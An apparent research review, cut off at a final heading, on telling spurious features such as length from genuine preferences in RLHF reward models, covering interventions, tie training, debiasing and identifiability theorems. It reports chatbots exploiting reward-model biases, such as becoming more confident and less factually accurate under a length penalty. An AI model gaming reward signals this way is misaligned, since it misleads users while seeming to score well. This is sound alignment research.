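Ng and colleagues' method still needs annotator identities when annotators choose among three options, because the econometric theorem requires the features to be listed in advance. If the list includes correctness, clarity and length, anonymous choices among three options could in principle show what proportion of people ignore each one. Neither theorem covers anonymous choices when the features are also unknown.

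### What a dataset would have to record

Trying the method would require the full text of the answers and an identifier for each annotator that stays the same across judgements. Each annotator would also have to judge many varied answers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that varied pairs from one person determine that person's weights, but the number of pairs must grow with the number of features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the language model LLaMA 7B represents a text with 4,096 numbers. If an annotator's reward could depend on any of these numbers, the annotator would have to judge at least 4,096 different pairs, each often enough to establish a probability for it.

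Sharing information between annotators reduces this burden, which is why Ng and colleagues learn one set of factors for everyone. *One for All* (2022) studies a related problem, in which all users share one way of measuring the distance between items but each user has their own parameters. It works out how many items and comparisons per user are needed to recover both, starting with noiseless measurements.

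It would also be worth asking some annotators to judge the same pair twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that repeated judgements can separate lasting differences between people from momentary inconsistency, which anonymous choices can't do. Suppose again that half the annotators favour length with a weight of 2 and half dislike it equally. Two different people disagree about a pair that differs only in length 50% of the time, while one person judging it twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50%. Without such a gap, there are no stable differences for the method to use. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people abstain, since a forced choice hides ties.

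The usual format for preference data, as in Liu and colleagues' survey, leaves most of this out, including who made each choice. The public dataset HelpSteer3 includes separate ratings from several annotators for each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses these ratings, which show how much people disagree about a pair and how strongly they feel. But unless each annotator keeps the same identifier across pairs, the ratings can't be used to tell whether someone who favoured the longer answer once tends to do so.

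The ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* come closer to what the theorem requires, because they are numerical and linked to the people who gave them. There were plenty of raters, but each rated only about 21 answers. That might be enough to roughly estimate a few weights per person, but not to establish that any weight is exactly zero.

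## Do interventions and named attributes show which features are spurious?

Environments and differences between annotators help only if the data happen to vary in the right way. Researchers can also intervene to create the variation themselves, changing one feature of an answer and asking for a new judgement, or they can name a suspected feature and record its value for every answer. An intervention shows whether a feature affects people's choices, and naming a feature makes it possible to remove it, but neither shows whether the commissioner wants the reward model to reward that feature.

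### Padding an answer and asking again

In the earlier example, annotators give correctness a weight of 1.10 and either length or thoroughness a weight of 1.73. The longer answer in every recorded pair is also the more thorough one, so ordinary preferences cannot show which of the two annotators react to. Padding can, because it adds length without adding thoroughness. Padding a shorter, more correct answer until it is the longer one raises its chance of winning from 35% to 94% if annotators react to length, and leaves it at 35% if they react to thoroughness.

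A simpler test compares an answer with a padded copy that is equally correct and thorough. Another replaces filler with useful detail and keeps the length the same. The table shows how often annotators should prefer the edited copy to the original, including when they react instead to something that usually accompanies both length and thoroughness, such as a confident tone.

| Edited copy | Annotators react to length | They react to thoroughness | They react to tone |
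|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Same length, more detail | 50% | 85% | 50% |

Twenty judgements of padded copies would typically multiply the odds in favour of the true account by about 200 if that account is length, and by about 800 if it is thoroughness.

The test also works when length accounts for only part of the weight. If padded copies win 70% of the time, the weight on length is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, about half of the 1.73. The rest is on thoroughness or other qualities that go with length.

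All this assumes that the edit changes only length. But padding also makes an answer more repetitive, which annotators may dislike. If they dislike repetition as much as they like length, padded copies win half the time, and the annotators appear indifferent to length. Trying several kinds of padding helps, because they are unlikely to have the same side effects.

Even a perfect edit reveals only that a feature moves judgements, and leaves open whether it should.

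### When ordinary preferences are enough

Existing preferences reveal the same effects without the cost of new judgements, under two assumptions of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar described earlier. The first is that no hidden trait affects both which pairs annotators see and which answers they prefer. The second is that every combination of features occurs. The length and thoroughness example violates the second assumption because no pair has a longer answer that is less thorough, but padding the less thorough answer creates such pairs.

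The first assumption often fails too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that many preference datasets are collected opportunistically from chatbot users, who ask their own questions and then judge the answers. Their example of medical experts who like jargon shows how such data can mislead. For illustration, suppose half the annotators are experts, who give jargon a weight of 2, and the other half are lay people, who give it a weight of −2. Suppose also that the two answers differ in jargon in 80% of the experts' pairs but only 20% of the lay people's.

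Experts then judge 80% of the pairs that differ in jargon, and the answer with more jargon wins 73% of those pairs. A reward model would learn that people like jargon, even though the population is evenly divided. If researchers assigned the same pairs to annotators at random, the answer with more jargon would win 50% of them, but length and thoroughness would still be correlated.

### Training on ties

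Edited answers can also serve as training data. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add "ties" to the preference data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, such as length, with the winner chosen at random. Any weight a learner puts on length makes it worse at predicting these random choices, so training on ties pushes that weight towards zero.

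They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chatbot's own probabilities define an implicit reward, which they assume is a weighted sum of genuine and spurious features. Let μ be the average difference in features between the winning and losing answers, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of those differences. If differences in reward are small, the learned weights θ, measured as changes from the starting chatbot, satisfy

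Σθ = (2/β)·μ

where β controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions, either of which generally leads to nonzero weights on spurious features. Winning answers may have more of the spurious feature on average, or differences in the spurious feature may be correlated with differences in a genuine one. Since μ and Σ describe the whole distribution, more data of the same kind does not help.

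The word "generally" matters because length can get zero weight even when both conditions hold. Suppose annotators ignore length (a = 2, b = 0) and the more correct answer is longer in 80% of pairs. Both conditions hold, since μ is 0.76 for correctness and 0.46 for length, and the average product of the two differences is 0.6. But with β = 1, the solution is 1.52 for correctness and 0 for length, because the two effects cancel. More broadly, if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and depend only on genuine features that the learner can use, fitting that formula to unlimited data gives the spurious features no weight. The theorem therefore matters when length carries information that the other features miss.

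That happens in the earlier example where the record of which answer is more correct is wrong 10% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula gives correctness a weight of 1.21 and length 0.61, although annotators ignore length. Adding an equal number of tied pairs whose answers differ only in length lowers the weight on length to 0.22 and raises that on correctness to 1.32.

Moya and colleagues derive a limit on what remains of the spurious weights. If the spurious features vary equally in all directions, then

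(weights with ties)/(weights without ties) ≤ αλ/(αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² measure how much the spurious features vary in ordinary pairs and in ties. With equal numbers and equal variation, at most half the weight remains. Greater contrast between tied answers reduces the limit further, but it reaches zero only if ties replace the ordinary data entirely.

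In the main experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, chose between two hotels at a time. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance and rating. Features such as the building's age and the size of the lobby correlated with value during training but did not affect it. Ties made up 70% of the training mixture.

| Training data | Accuracy with the training correlations | With the correlations suppressed | With the correlations reversed |
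|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

The gains are large, and performance on familiar data does not drop. The model trained with ties did better with reversed correlations than with suppressed ones, which is odd because weaker reliance on spurious features would not by itself produce that order. The test sets may have differed in difficulty.

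### Who decides that two answers are equal?

The researchers could construct good ties because they had written the formula for a hotel's value. For real answers, they suggest editing a known spurious feature, trying a list of candidate features such as verbosity and formatting, or pairing answers to different prompts if there are no candidates. They leave constructing ties automatically as an open problem.

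Which pairs count as ties also depends on what the developer wants. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature never changes people's preferences. But they also say they call features spurious because the correlations should not determine the chatbot's behaviour, even if the features can influence annotators. These two descriptions conflict when annotators favour length. The annotators would choose a padded copy 85% of the time, while a developer who wanted only correctness would still call the pair a tie. By labelling such pairs as ties, the developer states their intent through the training data.

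If the ties instead come from annotators' judgements, they reflect the annotators' biases. According to a reply in the discussion of a blog post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, ties cannot take a model beyond what looks good to a judge who makes a serious effort. They can still make it rely less on what looks good only at a glance.

A model learns nothing from a tie between two answers it already rewards equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under assumptions about how ties vary, the best rule that uses only the model's rewards is to pick the ties with the largest difference in reward between the two answers. With 500 ties in a similar hotel task, this rule gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a task where the spurious feature was the number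 of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

However, a large difference in reward can also mean that the pair is not a true tie. With weights of 1.21 on correctness and 0.61 on length, a true tie that differs only in length has a reward difference of 0.61. A mistaken tie, in which the longer answer is also more correct, has a difference of 1.82, so the rule would select the mistakes first. The experiments largely avoided this problem because the researchers controlled which features differed. *Selective Tie Learning* assumes a pool of ties already exists and does not address how to build a reliable one.

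### Recording a named attribute

A developer who suspects that length is a spurious feature can also record it for every answer, which requires no new judgements. Ng and colleagues cover this case in Theorem 1 of *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, whose Theorem 2 concerned differences between annotators. They assume that each text is a reversible function of hidden factors, some statistically related to the named attribute S (here, length) and the others independent of it. The theorem guarantees that the independent factors are identifiable as a group, even if the factors influence one another.

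The main assumption is that the attribute S changes the distribution of texts enough. For any set of texts that can't be defined using the independent factors alone, at least two values of S must give the set different probabilities.

The proof is by contradiction. The method looks for learned features that are independent of S, which means the probability of any range of their values is the same for every value of S. If the learned features depended on a spurious factor, some range of values would correspond to a set of texts that can't be defined without that factor. By assumption, the probability of that set changes with S, so the features would not be independent of S.

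Two values of the attribute can be enough for this argument. Suppose 60% of both short and long answers are correct, and 30% of short answers and 80% of long ones contain padding. A learner might propose a mixed feature that is present when an answer is either correct without padding or incorrect with it. This feature occurs in 54% of short answers and 44% of long ones, so it is not independent of length and the method rejects it. An earlier theorem needed 2n + 1 values of the attribute for n spurious factors because it identified each factor separately, whereas Ng and colleagues only need to exclude them as a group.

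But two values are not always enough. If exactly half the answers were correct, the mixed feature would occur in 50% of both short and long answers, and the method could not reject it. Continuous factors are even harder. Suppose an answer's padding score z is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 1 in long answers and −1 in short ones. Then z² has the same distribution in both groups, so "quality plus z²" is independent of the attribute even though it depends on padding.

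A third group with an average padding score of 0 would reveal this feature, because z² would average 1 there instead of 2. But a function like this exists for any finite number of continuous distributions. So when the factors are continuous, no finite number of attribute values can satisfy the assumption exactly as stated. I would therefore give more weight to the experiments than to the guarantee.

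### Results with a named attribute, and what it may remove

Ng and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a compression network described earlier, to represent each text as two sets of numbers. A penalty makes one set independent of the named attribute, and they fit the reward model to that set alone. On artificial data with two attribute values, the learned numbers and the true independent factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

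They also tested the method on two kinds of text. In the first, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some answers so that agreement with the user correlated with correctness in the training data. In the second, the task was to judge whether shoe reviews were positive, and the positive reviews in the training data were about colour and the negative ones about size. The table shows the lowest accuracy across test sets with different strengths of correlation.

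| Reward model | Agreement with the user | Topic of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the independent factors | 63% | 60% |
| Trained with a penalty for dependence on the attribute | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The method clearly did best but was not much better than chance. Another comparison on the shoe reviews suggests that much of the improvement came from the autoencoder itself. A reward model that used all the autoencoder's numbers, including the supposedly spurious ones, scored 55%. Removing those raised the score to 60% and reduced a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

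The retained factors must be independent of the named attribute, so the method may discard anything correlated with it, which may also limit accuracy. If stronger language models write answers that are longer and more correct, correctness depends statistically on length, and the theorem does not guarantee that the method will retain correctness. The agreement test has the same problem if the named attribute is the added phrase. With equal numbers of the two types of prompt, 80% of the training answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. A method that removed everything related to the phrase would also remove some information about correctness.

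An intervention would avoid this loss. Adding the phrase to an answer does not change whether the answer is correct, so comparing the two versions separates the effect of the phrase from the effect of correctness. Recording which existing answers contain the phrase shows only which features occur together.

### Why a guarantee needs named groups

Research on fairness faces a similar problem. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) adjust a trained classifier to satisfy statistical parity, meaning that its average prediction differs between groups by at most ε. Their algorithm shifts the classifier's scores by a separate amount for each group and randomises some decisions near the threshold. They prove that the result satisfies parity on the training sample and approximately satisfies it on new data. The algorithm needs to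 know which group each input belongs to.

Someone must specify the groups for parity, because only a constant classifier satisfies it with ε = 0 for every possible way of dividing the inputs. If the predictions are not all equal, putting the inputs with above-average predictions in one group and the rest in another gives groups with different averages. Allowing a small ε helps little, because a classifier that gives a definite yes to half the inputs and a definite no to the others has a gap of 1 under this division.

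The same reasoning applies to reward models. A useful reward model must give some answers higher rewards than others, so it cannot be neutral between all possible groups of answers. Someone has to specify that long and short answers should receive the same average reward, and that correct and incorrect ones should not. If a developer named correctness instead of length as the attribute to neutralise, an algorithm of this kind would remove the reward for correctness.

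### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Even a well-chosen attribute may not be enough, because a chatbot can exploit other features that the reward model favours. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to earn high scores from a reward model, and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer. They used four random seeds at each of three penalty levels.

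As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely explanation is that hedging takes extra words and reward models give higher scores to a confident tone.

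A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence vary normally across the starting chatbot's answers, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because hedged answers are longer. The reward model gives each a weight of 1. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot, and with that penalty set to 1, the average of each feature changes by

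own weight + correlation × the other feature's weight

Length and confidence therefore both rise by 0.5. If the developer removes length from the reward, average length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5, even though its weight in the reward hasn't changed. If the starting chatbot's length and confidence instead have a correlation of +0.5, removing length reduces the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

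The effect of a correction thus depends on the chatbot, which a test on a fixed set of answers does not show. Theorem 3.9 of Lamparth and colleagues proves this by constructing four starting chatbots. The reward model, the correction, the test answers and even the true reward are the same in all four cases, so every score computed on the test answers is the same too. The results of training differ:

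| Starting chatbot | Effect of the correction on true reward | Effect on other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| First | improves | none |
| Second | improves | changes at least one |
| Third | does not improve | changes at least one |
| Fourth | worsens | none |

Theorem 3.10 shows that developers can distinguish these outcomes by comparing the chatbot's answers after training with and without the correction, on both true reward and the average level of every other spurious feature. This requires a measure of true reward and a list of spurious features, which developers do not have if they are still trying to find out which features are spurious.

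In practice, people settle for partial measures. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. They also re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across one set of test answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before the correction.

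They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained chatbot's answers, and repeating the test with a second starting chatbot. This check covers only the tracked features, so the chatbot could still have shifted to a bias that nobody thought to measure.

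## Can anything short of stated intent tell a shared human bias from a preference?

The hardest case for the methods described so far is a bias that everyone shares. If every annotator favours length, in every data source and every padding test, then comparing sources or annotators cannot reveal the bias, because these comparisons work only when a bias varies between sources or is missing in some annotators.

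A commissioner who wants only correctness can declare length spurious. But many commissioners want answers that people really value, which is a less definite goal. For them, it matters whether the annotators value length or are merely biased towards it.

### Two readings of the same choices

In the earlier example, annotators gave correctness a weight of 1.10 and either length or thoroughness a weight of 1.73. Suppose padding tests show that the 1.73 is entirely for length. Annotators then choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one 65% of the time.

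Their choices depend on how much more one answer is worth to them than the other, plus any systematic error in their judgement:

P(Y = +1) = σ(difference in worth + error)

| Reading | Difference in worth | Error |
|---|---|---|
| They value length | 1.10·X1 + 1.73·X2 | 0 |
| They are biased towards length | 1.10·X1 | 1.73·X2 |

The readings give the same sum for every pair anyone could write, so no new pair can help choose between them. This includes padded pairs, which could separate length from thoroughness. Any other way of dividing the 1.73 between worth and error fits just as well.

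However, a chatbot that writes longer answers is serving people if they value length, and exploiting a weakness if they are biased towards it.

### Why behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

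Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Annotators who choose long, correct answers could therefore want short, wrong ones, if their judgement were bad enough. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions can never be distinguished using comparisons, but they avoided this problem by assuming a correct model of how people choose.

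The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more environments or experiments would add no information.

A machine acting on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, is at least half of the worst possible. For example, suppose a chatbot can write a long or a short answer, and people assign a reward of 1 to one kind and −1 to the other. Always writing long answers has a regret of 0 or 2, depending on which kind people want. Choosing at random has an average regret of 1 either way, and no policy guarantees less.

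### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Results like the first theorem usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores its input seems contrived. The more surprising part of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

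- The person wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time.

For any compatible pair (p, R), applying p to R produces the behaviour π, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for π. Once π is available, each of the three absurd explanations takes only a few more lines to write. All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation.

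Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so does a person who wants the reverse of R and whose planner reverses its input before doing what p does. This second explanation is almost as simple, since it adds only two minus signs. Applied to the annotators, it describes people who dislike correctness and length and reliably pick the answer that is worse by their own standards.

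In the running example, the readings all use the same two numbers, 1.10 and 1.73, and differ only in where they put the second. Applying simplicity only to the planner would favour the reading with no error, so every shared bias would count as something people value. Applying it only to the reward would have the opposite effect. Armstrong and Mindermann reject both restrictions because each still allows some of the absurd explanations. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

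These results hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The paper also conjectures that any realistic account of human goals and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. It supports this with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. A realistic account would have to state how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the result about opposites does not depend on this conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot recover what people want.

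### Shared assumptions about people

People can usually tell a friend's mistake from an odd preference, and others tend to agree with their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorems apply to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a rational choice.

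If so, a developer could build the same assumptions into a method. It is worth trying a few on the annotators who favour length.

Using the Bradley–Terry formula means assuming that people's errors are random, which rules out shared biases in advance. Anything that systematically shifts people's choices then counts as reward, so if they consistently choose longer answers, length counts as something they value.

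Another possibility is to trust careful judgements over hasty ones. Suppose annotators give length a weight of 1.73 when rushed and 0.40 when they have plenty of time. The natural reading is that the difference of 1.33 is bias. Most people would probably accept that, though someone could object that people who deliberate for a long time talk themselves out of things they enjoy. But if the weight stays at 1.73 however long they think, this method would classify length as a value, which could be wrong because some biases survive reflection.

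One could also examine how people reach their decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confident manner. Her decision is the same either way, but the steps leading to it differ. Similarly, an annotator who uses length as a quick guide to quality reasons differently from one who enjoys reading long answers. However, telling these cases apart requires knowing what the steps inside a person's head represent, which is itself a hard problem.

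The evidence on how far people share such assumptions is mixed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known decision problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases. If everyone is biased towards length and nobody recognises it as a bias, the shared assumption will be that long answers are better.

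The reply therefore works best for obvious biases, where it is least needed. Nearly everyone would agree that copying and pasting a paragraph adds nothing to an answer, but people would agree much less about a confident tone, a friendly opening or a third example. Even where the reply works, it relies on a standard of good judgement that somebody had to supply in addition to the choices.

### A fixed bias and one that depends on beliefs

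Some biases leave traces in behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The user updates their beliefs correctly after each payoff, but may misperceive the payoff. An observer sees only the choices and has to work out whether the user is biased.

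They first consider a fixed bias. The user perceives a payoff of 1 as 1 with probability u, and a payoff of 0 as 1 with probability v. If an option really pays 1 with probability μ, the user sees it pay 1 with probability

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

The paper proves that this user makes the same choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased user in a world where each option really pays 1 with probability ν. The proof goes round by round. Both users start with the same beliefs, so one is as likely as the other to choose any given option. They are then equally likely to see a payoff of 1, so their beliefs still match and the same argument applies to the next round.

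The bias can even reverse the ranking. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that gives a reward 60% of the time seems to give one 50% of the time, and an option that gives a reward 20% of the time seems to give one 70% of the time. The user will come to prefer the worse option, and an observer who trusts the user's choices will conclude that it is better. In simulations with these and five other settings, classifiers trained to tell biased from unbiased users were right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing.

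Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident users are in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. The observer can test for this by making a favoured option fail repeatedly.

Suppose the user starts as if they had seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so they expect it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed 23% of the time and will usually switch. A user who perceives every failure as a success expects 95% and stays. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types almost completely, compared with a guaranteed limit of 260. When the observer could not force the user to keep choosing the option, separating them took 27 rounds. The simulated bias was extreme, since a user with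 these starting beliefs would misperceive more than 99.9% of failures.

The test works because the confirmation bias changes as the user's beliefs change. An unbiased user would behave the same way only if the option kept succeeding, and the observer knows that it is failing. A fixed bias can be indistinguishable from a different world even during the test. If v = 0, for example, biased and unbiased users both perceive a forced failure as a failure, so they react identically. If v is above 0, the biased user perceives some forced failures as successes, which creates a difference. The paper does not work out how large that difference is, or settle whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

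Researchers could adapt this test to preference data by showing annotators a series of long answers that turn out to be wrong. Annotators who favour length because they expect long answers to be accurate should gradually stop. Those who continue may like length for its own sake, have a fixed bias towards it, or be ignoring the evidence, and the test would not distinguish between these explanations.

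The result also doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the observer already knows that the user wants payoffs, that a forced failure is worth nothing, and that the user has one of two specified planners. Without those assumptions, the observer couldn't rule out that a user who sticks with a failing option likes it. To judge annotators the same way, the observer would have to know already that padding is worth nothing, which is the point in dispute.

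### Preferences that nobody had settled

Asking whether annotators value length or are biased toward it assumes that they have settled values for a bias to distort. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that annotators can misread the quality they are meant to judge, and they also doubt that every annotation reflects a preference. They cite a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and many people's answers on several issues looked random. In other experiments, people chose one option over another but then rated the rejected option higher.

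Annotations range from non-opinions to stable preferences. Some annotators have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so different wording may produce a different answer. Others have stable preferences. A reward model trained only on the choices cannot distinguish these cases. For example, suppose an annotator picks one answer over another 75% of the time. The annotator may have weighed the answer's merits and mildly favoured it, or may always pick whichever answer appears first, if this one appeared first 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the answer a reward 1.10 higher than the alternative's in both cases.

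This problem, unlike the split between value and bias, can partly be tested with more choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions later, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. They found that inconsistency in two existing datasets pushed ratings in particular directions rather than at random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

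These figures show that the labels depend heavily on whose answers are counted. They don't show that the remaining labels are closer to what people value, since consistent annotators may differ from inconsistent ones in other ways. If annotators' liking for length disappeared whenever someone reworded the instructions, there would be little reason to treat it as a value. But the tests can't resolve the hardest case, where annotators favour length every time, because a stable bias would pass them just as a stable preference would.

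### How little intent is enough?

So far, every way of telling a shared bias from a preference has relied on someone's standard of what is good, though telling them apart can require very little information.

Suppose there are k candidate readings of what the reward model should reward, and someone who knows the right one answers yes-or-no questions about it. Since m answers can divide the readings into at most 2^m groups, identifying the right one with certainty takes at least log₂ k answers (log₂ k bits) in the worst case.

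When there are only two possible readings, one bit of information is enough to decide between them. If length is a value, a long, wrong answer deserves a higher reward than a short, correct one (1.73 versus 1.10), but if length is a bias, the short, correct answer deserves the higher reward. A million ordinary choices did not show which reading was right, but a single trusted verdict on such a pair does.

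The verdict has to come from someone who is saying what the reward model should reward, such as the commissioner. Another annotator's choice would not help distinguish the two readings, because both predict that annotators pick the long, wrong answer 65% of the time. The trusted verdict is therefore a statement of intent, given as an example instead of a description.

The two readings also have to disagree about the pair. If the weights were 2 for correctness and 1 for length, both readings would favour the short, correct answer. A better question would then be whether a padded copy deserves a higher reward than the original.

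Distinguishing more candidates takes more answers. The commissioner may think length is worth something, but less than 1.73. If reward rises in proportion to length, each verdict on a well-chosen pair can halve the range of possible values, so four verdicts narrow it to a range of about 0.11. If any combination of ten suspected features could be unwanted, there are 1,024 possible readings, and distinguishing them takes at least ten answers. If exactly one of the ten is unwanted, four answers are enough. More answers are needed if some are mistaken. A verdict that is right only 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, so ten bits would take at least 19 such verdicts.

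These are minimum figures, and they assume that someone has already listed the candidate readings and found pairs that separate them.

### Finding the pairs worth asking about

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, automate part of this work. In their example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds, since both fit the training labels. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

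Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. Diversify. Train one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must predict the training labels well. A penalty also makes the heads' predictions as statistically independent as possible on a second set of examples, which has no labels and comes from the conditions where the model will be used.
2. Disambiguate. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask for their labels, and keep the head that gets the most right.

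The penalty asks for independence instead of maximum disagreement because a head that always contradicted another would be using the same feature in reverse.

The researchers tested DivDis on a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which the background matched the bird in every training image. With two heads and 16 labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, apparently because both had learned the background. With four labels, DivDis also did better than two methods that adjusted a single model using 128 labels. In a simpler test with pairs of images, one label was enough.

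The results are mixed. When the researchers used group labels to choose both methods' settings, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% on the standard version of the CelebA face photographs, compared with 81.1% for another method. DivDis did better than that method when they chose settings by average accuracy.

DivDis would suit a preference dataset in which the more correct answer is always the longer one. One head could learn correctness and the other length, if some of the unlabelled pairs set a short, correct answer against a long, incorrect one. The labels used to choose between the heads would have to come from the commissioner, because annotators who share a bias towards length would probably pick the length head.

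The method is less useful if annotators have already judged many such pairs and favoured the long, wrong answers. A head that follows correctness alone then fits the training labels worse than one that also uses length, so the first stage does not favour it. The commissioner would have to supply the correctness-only interpretation as well as choose between the two.

### Letting a language model decide what is irrelevant

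A commissioner can write down what matters, for instance in a rubric for good answers, instead of judging examples. The commissioner can also delegate the question to a language model. These models are trained on a great deal of what people write about good and bad answers, so they may have learned the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in this way to find and reduce biases in existing reward models. One language model, the explainer, reads two answers and proposes features that could explain why the reward model scored one higher. Another model then rewrites the answers, adding a proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers train the explainer to prefer explanations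 that pass.

This part of the method needs no statement of intent, because it tests only what changes the reward model's scores. The explanations are far from perfect. For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, a general language model. But the explanations are more specific than a fixed list of qualities would allow.

The next step is to decide which of these features are biases. He and colleagues keep those that seem unrelated to the real quality of an answer, and they used GPT-5.5 to group and filter the candidates. From 50 pairs of answers, they arrived at six suspected biases in one reward model:

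- padding that repeats the content;
- polished, prestigious-sounding language;
- repeating the user's own context back to them;
- adding uses or topics beyond the question;
- more assertive wording;
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

The list is sensible, and most people would include padding, but whether some entries belong on it depends on the purpose. In the paper's example of the last item, an answer adds a confidence level of "80–90%" that nothing in the question supports. But a weather service would want its chatbot to state numerical uncertainty, and a counselling service might want its chatbot to repeat back what the user said. The filter applies a default idea of quality, and the commissioner has to check that this idea matches their own.

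The researchers tried to reduce the biases by taking pairs of answers that people had judged and adding one of the suspect features to the losing answer. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the winner. The table shows accuracy on a test of whether reward models resist superficial tricks.

| Reward model | Original | After training on more ordinary preferences | After training on the edited pairs |
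|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The edited pairs did best every time, but an equal amount of ordinary data produced more than half of the improvement. On another test of bias, the edited pairs had a clearer advantage for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. General accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

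The method still relies on people's original choices to decide which answer is better. If annotators chose many of the winners for their length, padding the losers weakens the link between length and winning, but does not correct the cases where the wrong answer won. He and colleagues filter the edited pairs to ensure that the winner really is better. This helps only to the extent that whoever does the filtering doesn't share the annotators' bias.

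### How much of a preference can people put into words?

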